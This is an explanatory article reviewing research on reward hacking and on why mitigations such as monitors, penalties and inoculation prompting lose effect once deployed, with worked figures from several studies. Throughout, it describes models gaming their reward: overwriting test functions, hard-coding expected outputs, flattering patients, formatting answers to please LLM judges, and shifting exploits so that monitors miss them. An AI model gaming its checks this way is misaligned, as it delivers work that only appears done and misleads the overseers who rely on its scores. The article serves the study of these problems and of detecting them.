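# Why mitigations against reward hacking weaken after deployment

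## Reward hacking, the measures against it, and what "after deployment" means

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without achieving the goal behind the score. It is a problem of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now also a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

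Researchers have devised many measures against reward hacking, called mitigations. Several do well in controlled experiments, but expectations for practical use are lower. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reduced hacking by up to 54.6% under controlled conditions. They warned that production systems would face worse trade-offs because tasks and conditions change over time (concept drift), agents learn to evade detectors, and false alarms are expensive. Their own applications were simulations, so this warning is a forecast rather than a measured result. Whether it is right depends largely on what counts as a hack, a mitigation and a deployment.

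### A coding agent and its tests

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Developers want a particular outcome, the true objective, but the training algorithm can only use a number. They therefore use a proxy reward, a number that a computer can calculate and that normally correlates with the outcome. For code, the proxy is usually based on automatic tests, because a program that passes them is probably correct.

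In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3.0 points if it passed the tests, and the algorithm shifted the model towards its higher-scoring answers. The set-up had one loophole, which was that an answer could define its own version of run_tests(), the function that checked it, and so replace the tests with something that any program passes. No prompt or example pointed the model to this loophole, and the model did not use it before training. Without a mitigation, every training run on these problems still ended in reward hacking, which for Wong and colleagues mostly means that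 answers exploiting the loophole outnumbered correct ones.

Around the time hacking breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt that compiles earns about 1.55 points on average (0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0). Overwriting the tests earns 3.5 points every time, so an algorithm that uses only the points will move the model towards doing this.

Some reward hacks don't look like cheating. In a medical chat environment by the same researchers, an answer earned 1.0 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The model learned to agree with patients, even though correct answers would have earned more points. The LessWrong forum post *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* counts such sycophancy as reward hacking, along with any other way of getting high reward without following the developer's intent.

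### Formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition. They wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

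J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable if it contains no such pair. With J₁ as the proxy and J₂ as the true reward, a move from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the real value. An unhackable proxy rules this out: an increase in expected proxy reward can never bring a decrease in expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house in which the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen each have a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it scores some plans of different true value equally but never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which together have twice the true value.

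Safe simplifications of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, two reward functions that are not constant can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of possible behaviour. Unless the two functions define the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. But for a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

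Practically every proxy in use is hackable by this standard, and Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even when the only reversals involve behaviour that would hardly ever emerge in training, and they stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) loosened the requirement by tying it to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward R over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, when J(π, R) < J(π_base, R). In one of the paper's examples, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator.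 Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes while everybody drives normally, but the correlation breaks down when a learning algorithm pushes speed as high as it can. Similarly, in the coding case, a passed test is good evidence of correct code when the answer comes from the untrained Qwen3-4B, but very poor evidence when it comes from the trained model.

This definition matters for deployment because evidence that a proxy is sound applies only to the kind of behaviour somebody checked it on. The definition is less useful for judging single attempts because it compares policies by their averages. A policy could overwrite some tests and still not count as hacking if it solved many more of the remaining problems. People who build detectors therefore use a simpler definition, in which an attempt is a hack if it gets its score through a flaw in the scoring.

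### Where mitigations act

Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers must limit either the policies available to training or the amount of optimisation. Mitigations used in practice go beyond these two limits, and they are easiest to sort by where they intervene.

Repairing the task or its grader removes the loophole, but somebody has to find the loophole first. One such repair is to run the tests where the model's code cannot reach them. Wong and colleagues use a version of their coding environment without the loophole as the standard that other mitigations should match.

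Some measures change what earns reward so that a high score follows the true objective more closely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this: splitting a single score into separate aspects, rewarding intermediate steps as well as final answers, and grading against written criteria. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function, and gives a proof that, under its assumptions, the result is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

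Penalising and screening both rely on a monitor, a system that examines each attempt during training and flags suspected hacks. Developers either penalise the flagged attempts by subtracting reward or screen them out of the training data. A penalty makes the model less likely to produce whatever the monitor caught, so it also carries more information than screening does about what the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states, and an LLM judge is another language model instructed to rate the answer for signs of hacking.

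Keeping the policy close to a trusted reference limits how far training can move it from behaviour on which the proxy is reliable. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a measure that also accounts for the situations the policy's actions lead to. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the model's processing of the prompt but not to its answers.

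Changing the training prompts affects what the model associates with the hack. In the best-known version, inoculation prompting, the training prompt openly requests the undesired behaviour so that the model learns to hack when asked and does so less when not asked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on coding data full of hacks wrote more correct solutions and hacked less if the training prompts included the request. Instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse, which suggests that the content of the request matters.

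Steering and blocking take place after training, while the model is in use. Steering adjusts the model's internal states as it works, and blocking stops outputs that a monitor flags. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, studies steering in coding agents that hardcode expected outputs or rewrite test suites.

All these measures except steering and blocking are applied during training. Once the model is in use, they affect it only through its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds.

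### How to measure a monitor

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. The base rate is the share of attempts that are hacks. Recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate attempts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged attempts that are hacks.

Shihab and colleagues provide realistic values, though for detectors in games, simulated robots and similar environments rather than for language models. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and judged 21.3% of them to be hacks. The combined detectors had 81.7% recall and 78.4% precision on these episodes. Scaled to 1,000 attempts and rounded, these figures give the following counts.

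| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 174 | 39 | 213 |
| Legitimate attempts | 48 | 739 | 787 |
| Total | 222 | 778 | 1,000 |

Recall is 174 out of 213, and precision is 174 out of 222. The false positive rate, derived from the other numbers, is 48 out of 787, or about 6%.

Recall and the false positive rate describe how the monitor treats each kind of attempt. Precision also depends on the base rate of hacks. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts were hacks and the monitor had the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag about 8 hacks and 60 legitimate attempts, and its precision would fall to roughly 12%. Precision measured in an experiment with many hacks is therefore a poor guide to precision where hacks are rare.

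Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers a flag. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise their precision to 85–90% and lower recall to 65–70%. Wong and colleagues instead set the threshold for their standard monitors to flag 5% of the legitimate attempts in a validation set, and accepted whatever recall resulted.

### Three meanings of "after deployment"

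Shihab and colleagues list drift, evasion and false alarms together as problems of "production deployment". The phrase covers at least three situations, and the causes do not affect all of them equally.

In the simplest sense, deployment means that a finished model, with fixed weights, is used on new tasks. Users bring tasks that the developers never tested, so drift can degrade a mitigation, and a monitor that blocks outputs can stop legitimate work. But the model cannot adapt to that monitor, because adaptation here means a change caused by training, and the model is no longer being trained. Wang and colleagues consider this the main theoretical advantage of safeguards applied during use.

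A model with fixed weights can still behave differently under different prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic puzzles whose checking code they could alter, with a sentence added to the prompt that hinted at the loophole. The models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts with that sentence and almost never without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a low hack rate under one kind of prompt does not guarantee a low rate under another. Evasive habits from earlier training also stay in the weights at release. And the software around a model can restore some of the optimisation pressure of training. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score is again optimising the proxy, through selection.

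A released model may also keep learning from its users. Suppose the developer of a coding assistant rewards the model whenever a programmer accepts a suggestion, and periodically updates its weights. Acceptance is then a proxy for useful code, and the model can learn to exploit it. If a monitor's flags enter the reward, the model can adapt to the monitor too. Meanwhile, the users and their projects change, and every false alarm either blocks a good answer or teaches the model to avoid one. All three causes can therefore act at once.

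Researchers often also use "deployment" to mean moving a method that worked in a research setting into a company's training runs, which need not involve customers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used inoculation prompting when training Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper adds that the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning. The policy may adapt to the mitigation because it is still training, often with more computing power and on a wider range of tasks than in the original experiment. False positives matter because they distort what the model learns.

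The biggest change in such a transfer is how much the developers know. Wong and colleagues worked with one model of four billion parameters and with loopholes they had identified in advance, so they could label every hack and measure each monitor's accuracy. They caution that hacks in most deployment settings are likely to be more diverse and harder to characterise, and that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Their most reliable probe prevented hacking without measurable evasion only when they trained it on the outputs of earlier runs and then repeated those runs, with the same random seeds, under its supervision. They think this would take too much computation for most production training.

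## What controlled tests of mitigations show

To test a mitigation, researchers usually let a system learn to hack, repeat the training with the mitigation added, and compare the two runs. They need to measure both the hack rate and how well the system does the intended task, because a mitigation can lower the hack rate by making the system worse at everything.

### Games, grids and simulated robots

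Shihab and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They trained agents in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robot movement tasks, three navigation grids, and three environments built to invite particular hacks. They used five standard learning algorithms and collected 15,247 episodes, or complete runs of a task. A panel of five experts first agreed on the true objective of each environment, such as completing the game in Atari or using energy efficiently in the robot tasks.

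Six detectors examined the episodes, and a weighted vote combined their results. One flagged an episode when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departed from its normal value, and another when the correlation between the two fell by more than 0.5. The other four looked for odd reward patterns, unusual action sequences, implausible scores, and unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward.

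The precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7% given earlier were measured on the 2,156 episodes that experts labelled. Recall was highest (87.1%) for agents that satisfied the letter of the reward but not its intent, and lowest (74.8%) for agents that tampered with the reward itself. The best general-purpose anomaly detector in the comparison had 72.4% precision and 67.1% recall. Labelling the other 13,091 episodes would have cost too much, so the researchers counted an episode as a hack if at least three detectors agreed. They left these episodes out of the accuracy figures because the detectors would have been scored against their own labels.

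These are good results, but two of the detectors need a running measure of the true objective, which Shihab and colleagues list as a limitation. Developers who had such a measure in production could often train on it directly and would need a detector much less.

They then tested four mitigations separately and in combination. They do not report the starting hack rate for these tests, so the last column below is based on an assumed rate of 21.3%, the rate among the expert-labelled episodes.

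| Technique | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance | Hack rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Reward rebalancing | 32.4% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Multi-objective rewards | 41.3% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| Combined | 54.6% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Even in the best result, roughly one episode in ten still involves a hack. Combining the techniques adds little. If each one removed its share of hacks independently, all four together would cut hacking by about 85%. The measured reduction was 54.6%, only 6.8 percentage points more than with adversarial training alone, which suggests that the techniques mostly stop the same hacks.

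The paper names the techniques without describing them, so it is hard to say more. The combination needs less extra computation than adversarial training alone (6.7% against 8.2%), which is puzzling if the combination includes adversarial training.

### The claim about production

Shihab and colleagues write in their abstract, "we find these trade-offs are more challenging in practice". In the discussion section, they attribute the difficulty to drift, evasion, false alarms and disagreement among stakeholders about the objective. The word "find" is too strong, because no experiment in the paper measures any of these effects on a mitigation, and they list validation on live systems as future work.

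The paper's only estimate of the size of the problem is that safety-critical users may accept just a 30–40% reduction in hacking, to avoid losing performance. From a starting rate of 21.3%, that would leave 12.8–14.9% of episodes as hacks. But this is a guess about what users would choose, not an estimate of how much a given mitigation would weaken in production. Someone working entirely in simulation could make the same choice by picking reward rebalancing, which cuts hacking by about a third and lowers performance by 3.2%. Safety-critical users also might not choose this way, since they have the most to lose from a hack.

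The three "application" studies in the same paper do not fill the gap, because they are simulations. They model a recommendation system rewarded for clicks rather than satisfaction, a competitive game that rewards wins rather than quality of play, and a robot rewarded for speed even when precision suffers. Hacking occurred in 11.6–18.7% of episodes before mitigation and 2.9–4.2% after it. Even pairing the lowest starting rate with the highest final rate gives a reduction of 64%, more than the 54.6% in the main test. The agents lost 3–18% of their performance, at worst about twice the 9.1% loss reported for the combined techniques. If these results carry over to practice, mitigations may remove a larger share of hacks there than in the main test, but sometimes with a greater loss of performance.

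The same three researchers later extended the work to language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The paper keeps the 54.6% figure and the mitigation table but makes a more modest claim about deployment. It drops the 30–40% figure and the reference to the cost of false positives. In one sentence in the limitations, the paper says that real-world deployment "would face additional challenges" and names drift, conflicting objectives and adaptation over longer training, citing earlier work by others for each. It also describes the three applications as controlled testbeds rather than production systems.

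The revision contains one comparison between more and less contrived settings. In 600 training runs in custom environments, the researchers varied the reward design. Rewards that closely followed the true objective lowered hacking by 31.2% (an effect size of 2.08 standard deviations), and frequent rewards lowered it by 18.7% (1.24 standard deviations). In the three application simulations, effect sizes were only 0.8 to 1.2. Akter and colleagues say they designed the custom environments to maximise contrast, and they expect smaller effects in real deployments. This is the closest either version comes to measuring a loss of effectiveness outside the most controlled conditions, but it compares two kinds of simulation and concerns reward design rather than the combined mitigation.

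### A stress test for LLM judges

The new part of the ACL paper deals with models that learn to please an LLM judge. Suppose a judge gives a summary a high score. The test rewrites the summary in a different format with the same content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and records how far the score drops (Δ_format). It then changes the content while keeping the format, and records that drop too (Δ_content). The gaming score is

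G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value above 0.6 counts as gaming. In one of the paper's examples, a clear and concise summary has drops of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35 and the summary passes. A repetitive one full of headers has 0.31 and −0.12, because changing its content actually raised the score. The test flags it, correctly, but G comes to about 1.6, although the paper states that G always lies between 0 and 1.

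The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on four tasks, using GPT-4 and a Llama model as judges. When they trained on summaries against the GPT-4 judge, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The paper gives the detector's overall precision as 74.2% and its recall as 78.6%, on 1,200 examples labelled by people. These cannot be the overall figures, because they are the same as those for summaries with the GPT-4 judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which are close to the average of the eight and are the better estimate.

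When the detector flagged too many outputs, Akter and colleagues lowered the scores of heavily formatted answers, varied the judge, or removed flagged examples from the training data. People then preferred the model's answers in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1% without mitigation. Using the same extra computation without the detector raised the figure only to 54.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from the detector. The stress test did worse on exploits that survive reformatting and on models trained to evade it.

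### Several interventions in one environment

*Countdown-Code* allows a more exact comparison because its true reward is easy to compute. The model receives a list of numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and can alter either. A separate program checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle. An attempt is a hack if it passes the returned tests but fails this check.

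Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every answer that passed the tests, as is usual, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in over 96% of attempts when fine-tuned first. The researchers compared interventions on this model, the most susceptible in the study.

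The first mitigation was an instruction not to alter the tests, in a mild and a strict version. Both reduced hacking quickly. The mild version left the share of correctly solved puzzles near 40%, but the strict version drove it to zero, which the hack rate alone would not show.

Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once the prompt no longer requested it, but the share of correct solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

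Penalties did better. A correct solution scored 1 point, a hack scored 1 − p, and a failed attempt scored 0, with p set at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout training. Even the largest penalty leaves some incentive to hack, because on a puzzle the model cannot solve, a hack still scores 0.25 and an honest failure scores 0. A model that always hacks averages 1 − p, while one that never hacks averages the share of puzzles it can solve. Never hacking therefore scores higher than always hacking only if the model can solve more than three quarters of the puzzles when p = 0.25, or more than a quarter when p = 0.75.

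Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other intervention. The other interventions all brought hacking below 20%.

The interventions need different information, and this affects how well they would carry over to other settings:

- Cleaning the fine-tuning data requires an exact check of every example, but only once and before training starts. The check has to be strict, since 1.2% of cheating examples was enough to cause the problem.
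- A penalty requires a way to recognise hacks during training. In *Countdown-Code* a comparison of files is enough, because every hack either rewrites the test file or alters the numbers or the target in the solution file.
- Training directly on the true reward, which is the same as setting p to 1, requires an exact check of every attempt.
- The instructions require somebody to know the loophole. Both defensive prompts named the test file and the function inside it, and the inoculation prompt explained how to override that function.

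The researchers also tested whether the penalties still worked on other tasks. They gave the trained models programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Here the models typically hacked by writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, rather than by replacing the tests as before. GPT-5-nano judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. The hack rate here is the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests.

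Without a penalty in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked at a rate of 0.38 on HumanEval and 0.14 on LeetCodeDataset. With the largest penalty, the rates were 0.15 and 0.03. The test resembles deployment in a simple sense, with fixed weights, new tasks and no monitor, and much of the penalty's benefit remained. The penalty reduced hacking by about 60% on HumanEval and nearly 80% on LeetCodeDataset, compared with at least 79% on the original puzzles. Because these rates are defined differently, the smaller reduction on HumanEval is only weak evidence that the mitigation weakened. But before any of this training, the model had hacked at a rate of only 0.03 on HumanEval. After training with the largest penalty, it hacked five times as often on this type of task, where it had never been penalised.

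### Penalties compared

The penalty in *Countdown-Code* could rely on a perfect signal because the researchers knew exactly which attempts were hacks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared penalties that rely on imperfect signals. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems. The reward and the loophole (permission to rewrite the tests) were much like those in Wong and colleagues' coding environment.

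Their own method looks for a "shortcut" signal in the model's internal states. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence expresses the intention to game a measure and the other the intention to do the job properly. For example, one sentence might be about closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other about fixing it. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a direction. The further an answer's internal state lies along this direction, the higher its shortcut score.

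The score, standardised among the answers to the same problem, is z. An answer with a below-average score keeps its reward r. For the others, the additive version subtracts αz, where α sets the strength of the penalty, and the multiplicative version changes the reward to

r′ = r × (1 − α·σ(z)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Wu and Tang describe this as a discount, but at their setting of α = 2 it is harsher than that. The term α·σ(z) is then always greater than 1, so any positive reward turns negative. A successful hack with z = 1 goes from 3.5 points to about −1.6. With α = 1 the same hack would keep about 0.9 points. This probably explains why the hack rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when they raised α from 1 to 2.

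They compared both versions with two alternatives. One removes the shortcut signal from the model's internal states while the model writes its training answers. The other penalises answers that an LLM judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, considers to be exploiting the evaluator. The table gives hack rates with the loophole open and the share of LeetCode test problems solved with it closed.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
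|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no mitigation | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Signal removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| LLM judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed, no mitigation | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty is the most effective mitigation for both models, and it also reduced hacking to 16–18% in two Qwen3 models. Wu and Tang chose α from tests on Phi-4-mini, so the results for the other models are fairer evidence. The LLM judge is fairly close in effectiveness, though it was given only a general instruction to look for exploitation. Wu and Tang attribute the judge's weaker result to the fact that it acts only when the model generates answers. This explanation doesn't hold up, because they also list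 the judge among the interventions applied during training.

Closing the loophole reduced hacking far more than any of the penalties did. When Phi-4-mini was trained without access to the tests and later given it, it hacked in 2.5% of attempts, a tenth of the rate under the best penalty. It also solved more problems. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is simpler than their method, and they present the open loophole as a way to study hacking rather than a realistic configuration. Developers need penalties mainly for loopholes they haven't found or can't close, and penalties are hardest to test on those loopholes.

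### What the tests hold fixed

All these experiments simplify the conditions under which a company would use a mitigation. Five simplifications matter most.

The researchers in these studies knew the loopholes in advance. In both coding studies, a model could cheat by rewriting the tests or, in *Countdown-Code*, also by changing the puzzle's numbers or target. Shihab and colleagues built some environments around particular hacks. Wu and Tang's methods depend less than most on knowing the loophole, since neither the sentence pairs nor the judge's instructions mention rewriting tests. But Wu and Tang still chose the strength of their penalty by measuring how often the model used the known loophole. A developer who didn't know the loophole could not tell whether a penalty strength of 2 was better than a strength of 1.

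Reliable labels are available in some controlled tests. *Countdown-Code* labels an attempt by checking its arithmetic, and Wu and Tang can see whether an answer rewrites the tests. Shihab and colleagues had no such check and could get expert labels for only about one episode in seven, even in games and simulations with agreed objectives. Even *Countdown-Code* needed an LLM judge once the hacks involved ordinary code.

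The mix of tasks, which stays the same during training, can determine whether hacking appears at all. When Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never settled into hacking. They then limited how many correct answers per step could influence training, and the tighter the limit, the sooner the model settled into hacking. Evaluating a model on tasks that are easy for it may therefore be of little help in predicting how it behaves on tasks it usually fails.

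Akter and colleagues use a frozen judge and limit their claims to judges that do not change during training. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction is also taken from the model before reinforcement learning. They found that training barely moved the direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between old and new, but they checked this on models trained without their penalty. Training without the penalty does not reward a model for changing how it represents shortcuts.

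Finally, the training runs are short. Wu and Tang trained for 200 steps, the *Countdown-Code* runs lasted a few hundred, and Akter and colleagues followed their language models over ten checkpoints. Stopping a run earlier or later can change its apparent result. Without any mitigation, Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because their own code could not pass the new tests. After about 10 steps they largely gave up and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they returned to hacking, now replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated the rest of the run. If Wu and Tang had stopped at step 20, they could have concluded that the models had abandoned hacking.

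## How changes in tasks, tools and models degrade a mitigation

After developers deploy a mitigation, they keep changing the conditions it operates in. For example, they give a coding agent new tools, replace its model, or sell it to customers with different rules. Any of these changes can make a monitor less accurate, even if nobody alters the monitor and no model has learned to evade it.

### Three kinds of drift

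Let x stand for everything a monitor sees of an attempt, such as the task, the code and the agent's commands. Let y be 1 if the attempt is a hack and 0 if it is legitimate. Their joint distribution is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x),

where P(x) is the probability of seeing x, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given x. Some researchers reserve the term "concept drift" for changes in P(y | x). *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), for example, calls these "real" drift and changes in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. In its broad sense, the term covers three changes.

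New inputs change the input distribution, P(x). For example, a coding agent that gains a web search tool can copy published solutions, which its monitor has never had to recognise. The monitor's recall falls if it misses these copies, and its false positive rate rises if it flags harmless searches.

A new base rate is a change in P(y), the shares of hacks and legitimate attempts. A more capable model, for example, may solve more problems honestly and hack less often. If its hacks and legitimate attempts each look as they did before, P(x | y) is unchanged and only precision falls.

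A new boundary between permitted and forbidden behavior changes P(y | x), the probability of label y (hack or not) given attempt x. Suppose a customer permits the agent to edit outdated tests. The monitor still flags the same edits as before, but many of these flags are now false positives, so precision falls and the false positive rate rises. If a customer instead forbids something that others allow, attempts that the monitor was right to ignore elsewhere become missed hacks, and recall falls.

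Malware research illustrates the base-rate case. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) trained detectors of malicious Android apps, then raised the share of malware in the test data by removing harmless apps. Recall stayed about the same while precision rose. Outside such experiments, the three changes tend to happen together. A new model may hack less often, use different exploits, and lead its users to set harder tasks.

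Drift can also weaken mitigations other than monitors. An instruction not to alter a particular test file, like the ones in *Countdown-Code*, doesn't cover a search tool the agent receives later.

### A change in what counts as a hack

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how changing the boundary of what counts as a hack can affect a detector, although the study was about how best to train detectors. The researchers collected 173,561 coding attempts by the model Qwen3-8B and labelled them under two definitions. The first counts any attempted shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected output. The second counts only shortcuts that work, meaning that the code passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. The researchers trained detectors on each definition and scored them on both.

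Each detector's performance is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen legitimate attempt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. One detector asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and classifies the resulting internal state. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, this detector, trained on successful shortcuts, had an AUC of 0.882 for successful shortcuts and 0.149 for attempted ones, so it usually ranked attempted shortcuts below legitimate work.

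The reason is that only 294 of the agent's 11,003 attempted shortcuts succeeded in the training data with editable tests, so the success-based labels taught the detector to treat more than 97% of the shortcuts as clean. A detector trained on attempts held up better when tested on successes, with its AUC falling only from 0.990 to 0.815. The mismatch was also much smaller on problems with read-only tests, where most shortcuts succeeded.

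Few companies would redefine hacking this drastically. But the attempts were identical under both definitions, so nobody could have found the problem by looking for unusual inputs.

### A shift from one hack to another

Recall is an average over different kinds of hack, so it can also fall when the mix changes, even if the definition and the monitor stay the same. For example, the stress test by Akter and colleagues tends to miss exploits that survive reformatting. They measured this weakness by building 150 examples of each of three such exploits: confident hallucination, sycophantic agreement and fabricated citations. They also tested a correlation tracker, which looks for a growing gap between the judge's scores and human ratings, and an ensemble that combines these two detectors with a check on reasoning. The table gives the recall of each method.

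| Detector | Format-based gaming | Confident hallucination | Sycophantic agreement | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | 76.4% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Correlation tracker | 48.2% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| Full ensemble | 79.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 74.6% |

Suppose that 90% of a model's gaming is format-based and 10% is confident hallucination. The stress test then catches 0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 14.2%, or about 70%, of the gaming. If the developers switch to a judge that gives less weight to formatting, the mix might move to 50/50, and recall would fall to about 45% even though the test would still catch each kind of gaming at the same rate.

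The full ensemble's recall would fall only from about 78% to 76%, because the correlation tracker's would improve from about 50% to 59%. This is a good argument for combining detectors with different weaknesses, but Akter and colleagues report only recall for this test, so the false positive rate is unknown. They also say that their system needs no new human labels after calibration, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that measures agreement with people. If the tracker does need fresh ratings, the ensemble will hold up only as long as people keep providing them.

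Developers can cause a similar shift by closing a loophole. Jiang and colleagues built a simple detector from 15 features of how an agent had edited the tests. Its AUC was 0.988 when the tests were editable. When they were read-only, the agent hard-coded outputs instead, which left no edits to detect, and the AUC fell to 0.500, no better than chance. A version that also looked for test inputs and outputs copied into the solution reached 0.973. Making the tests read-only may still have been worthwhile if it made hacking rarer overall.

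### Longer tasks and subtler hacks

Coding agents often work through long conversations with many tool calls, while several collections of reward hacks consist of short single answers. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set for these longer conversations. Its 517 trajectories, each the full record of a task, average 26 messages.

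The trajectories are synthetic. The researchers listed 54 types of hack and had Claude Opus 4.5 write conversations in which a coding agent commits them. They told the model to search the web for real incidents, to let the hack emerge gradually, and to keep it subtle. They also had it write conversations in which the agent works honestly on related tasks. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81% of them, which left 268 trajectories with hacks and 249 without.

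GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested as detectors, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time. This metric is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for legitimate trajectories, not the share of hacks found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Tossing a coin for each trajectory in the full set would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision, meaning it raised no false alarms, but scored poorly because it missed so many hacks.

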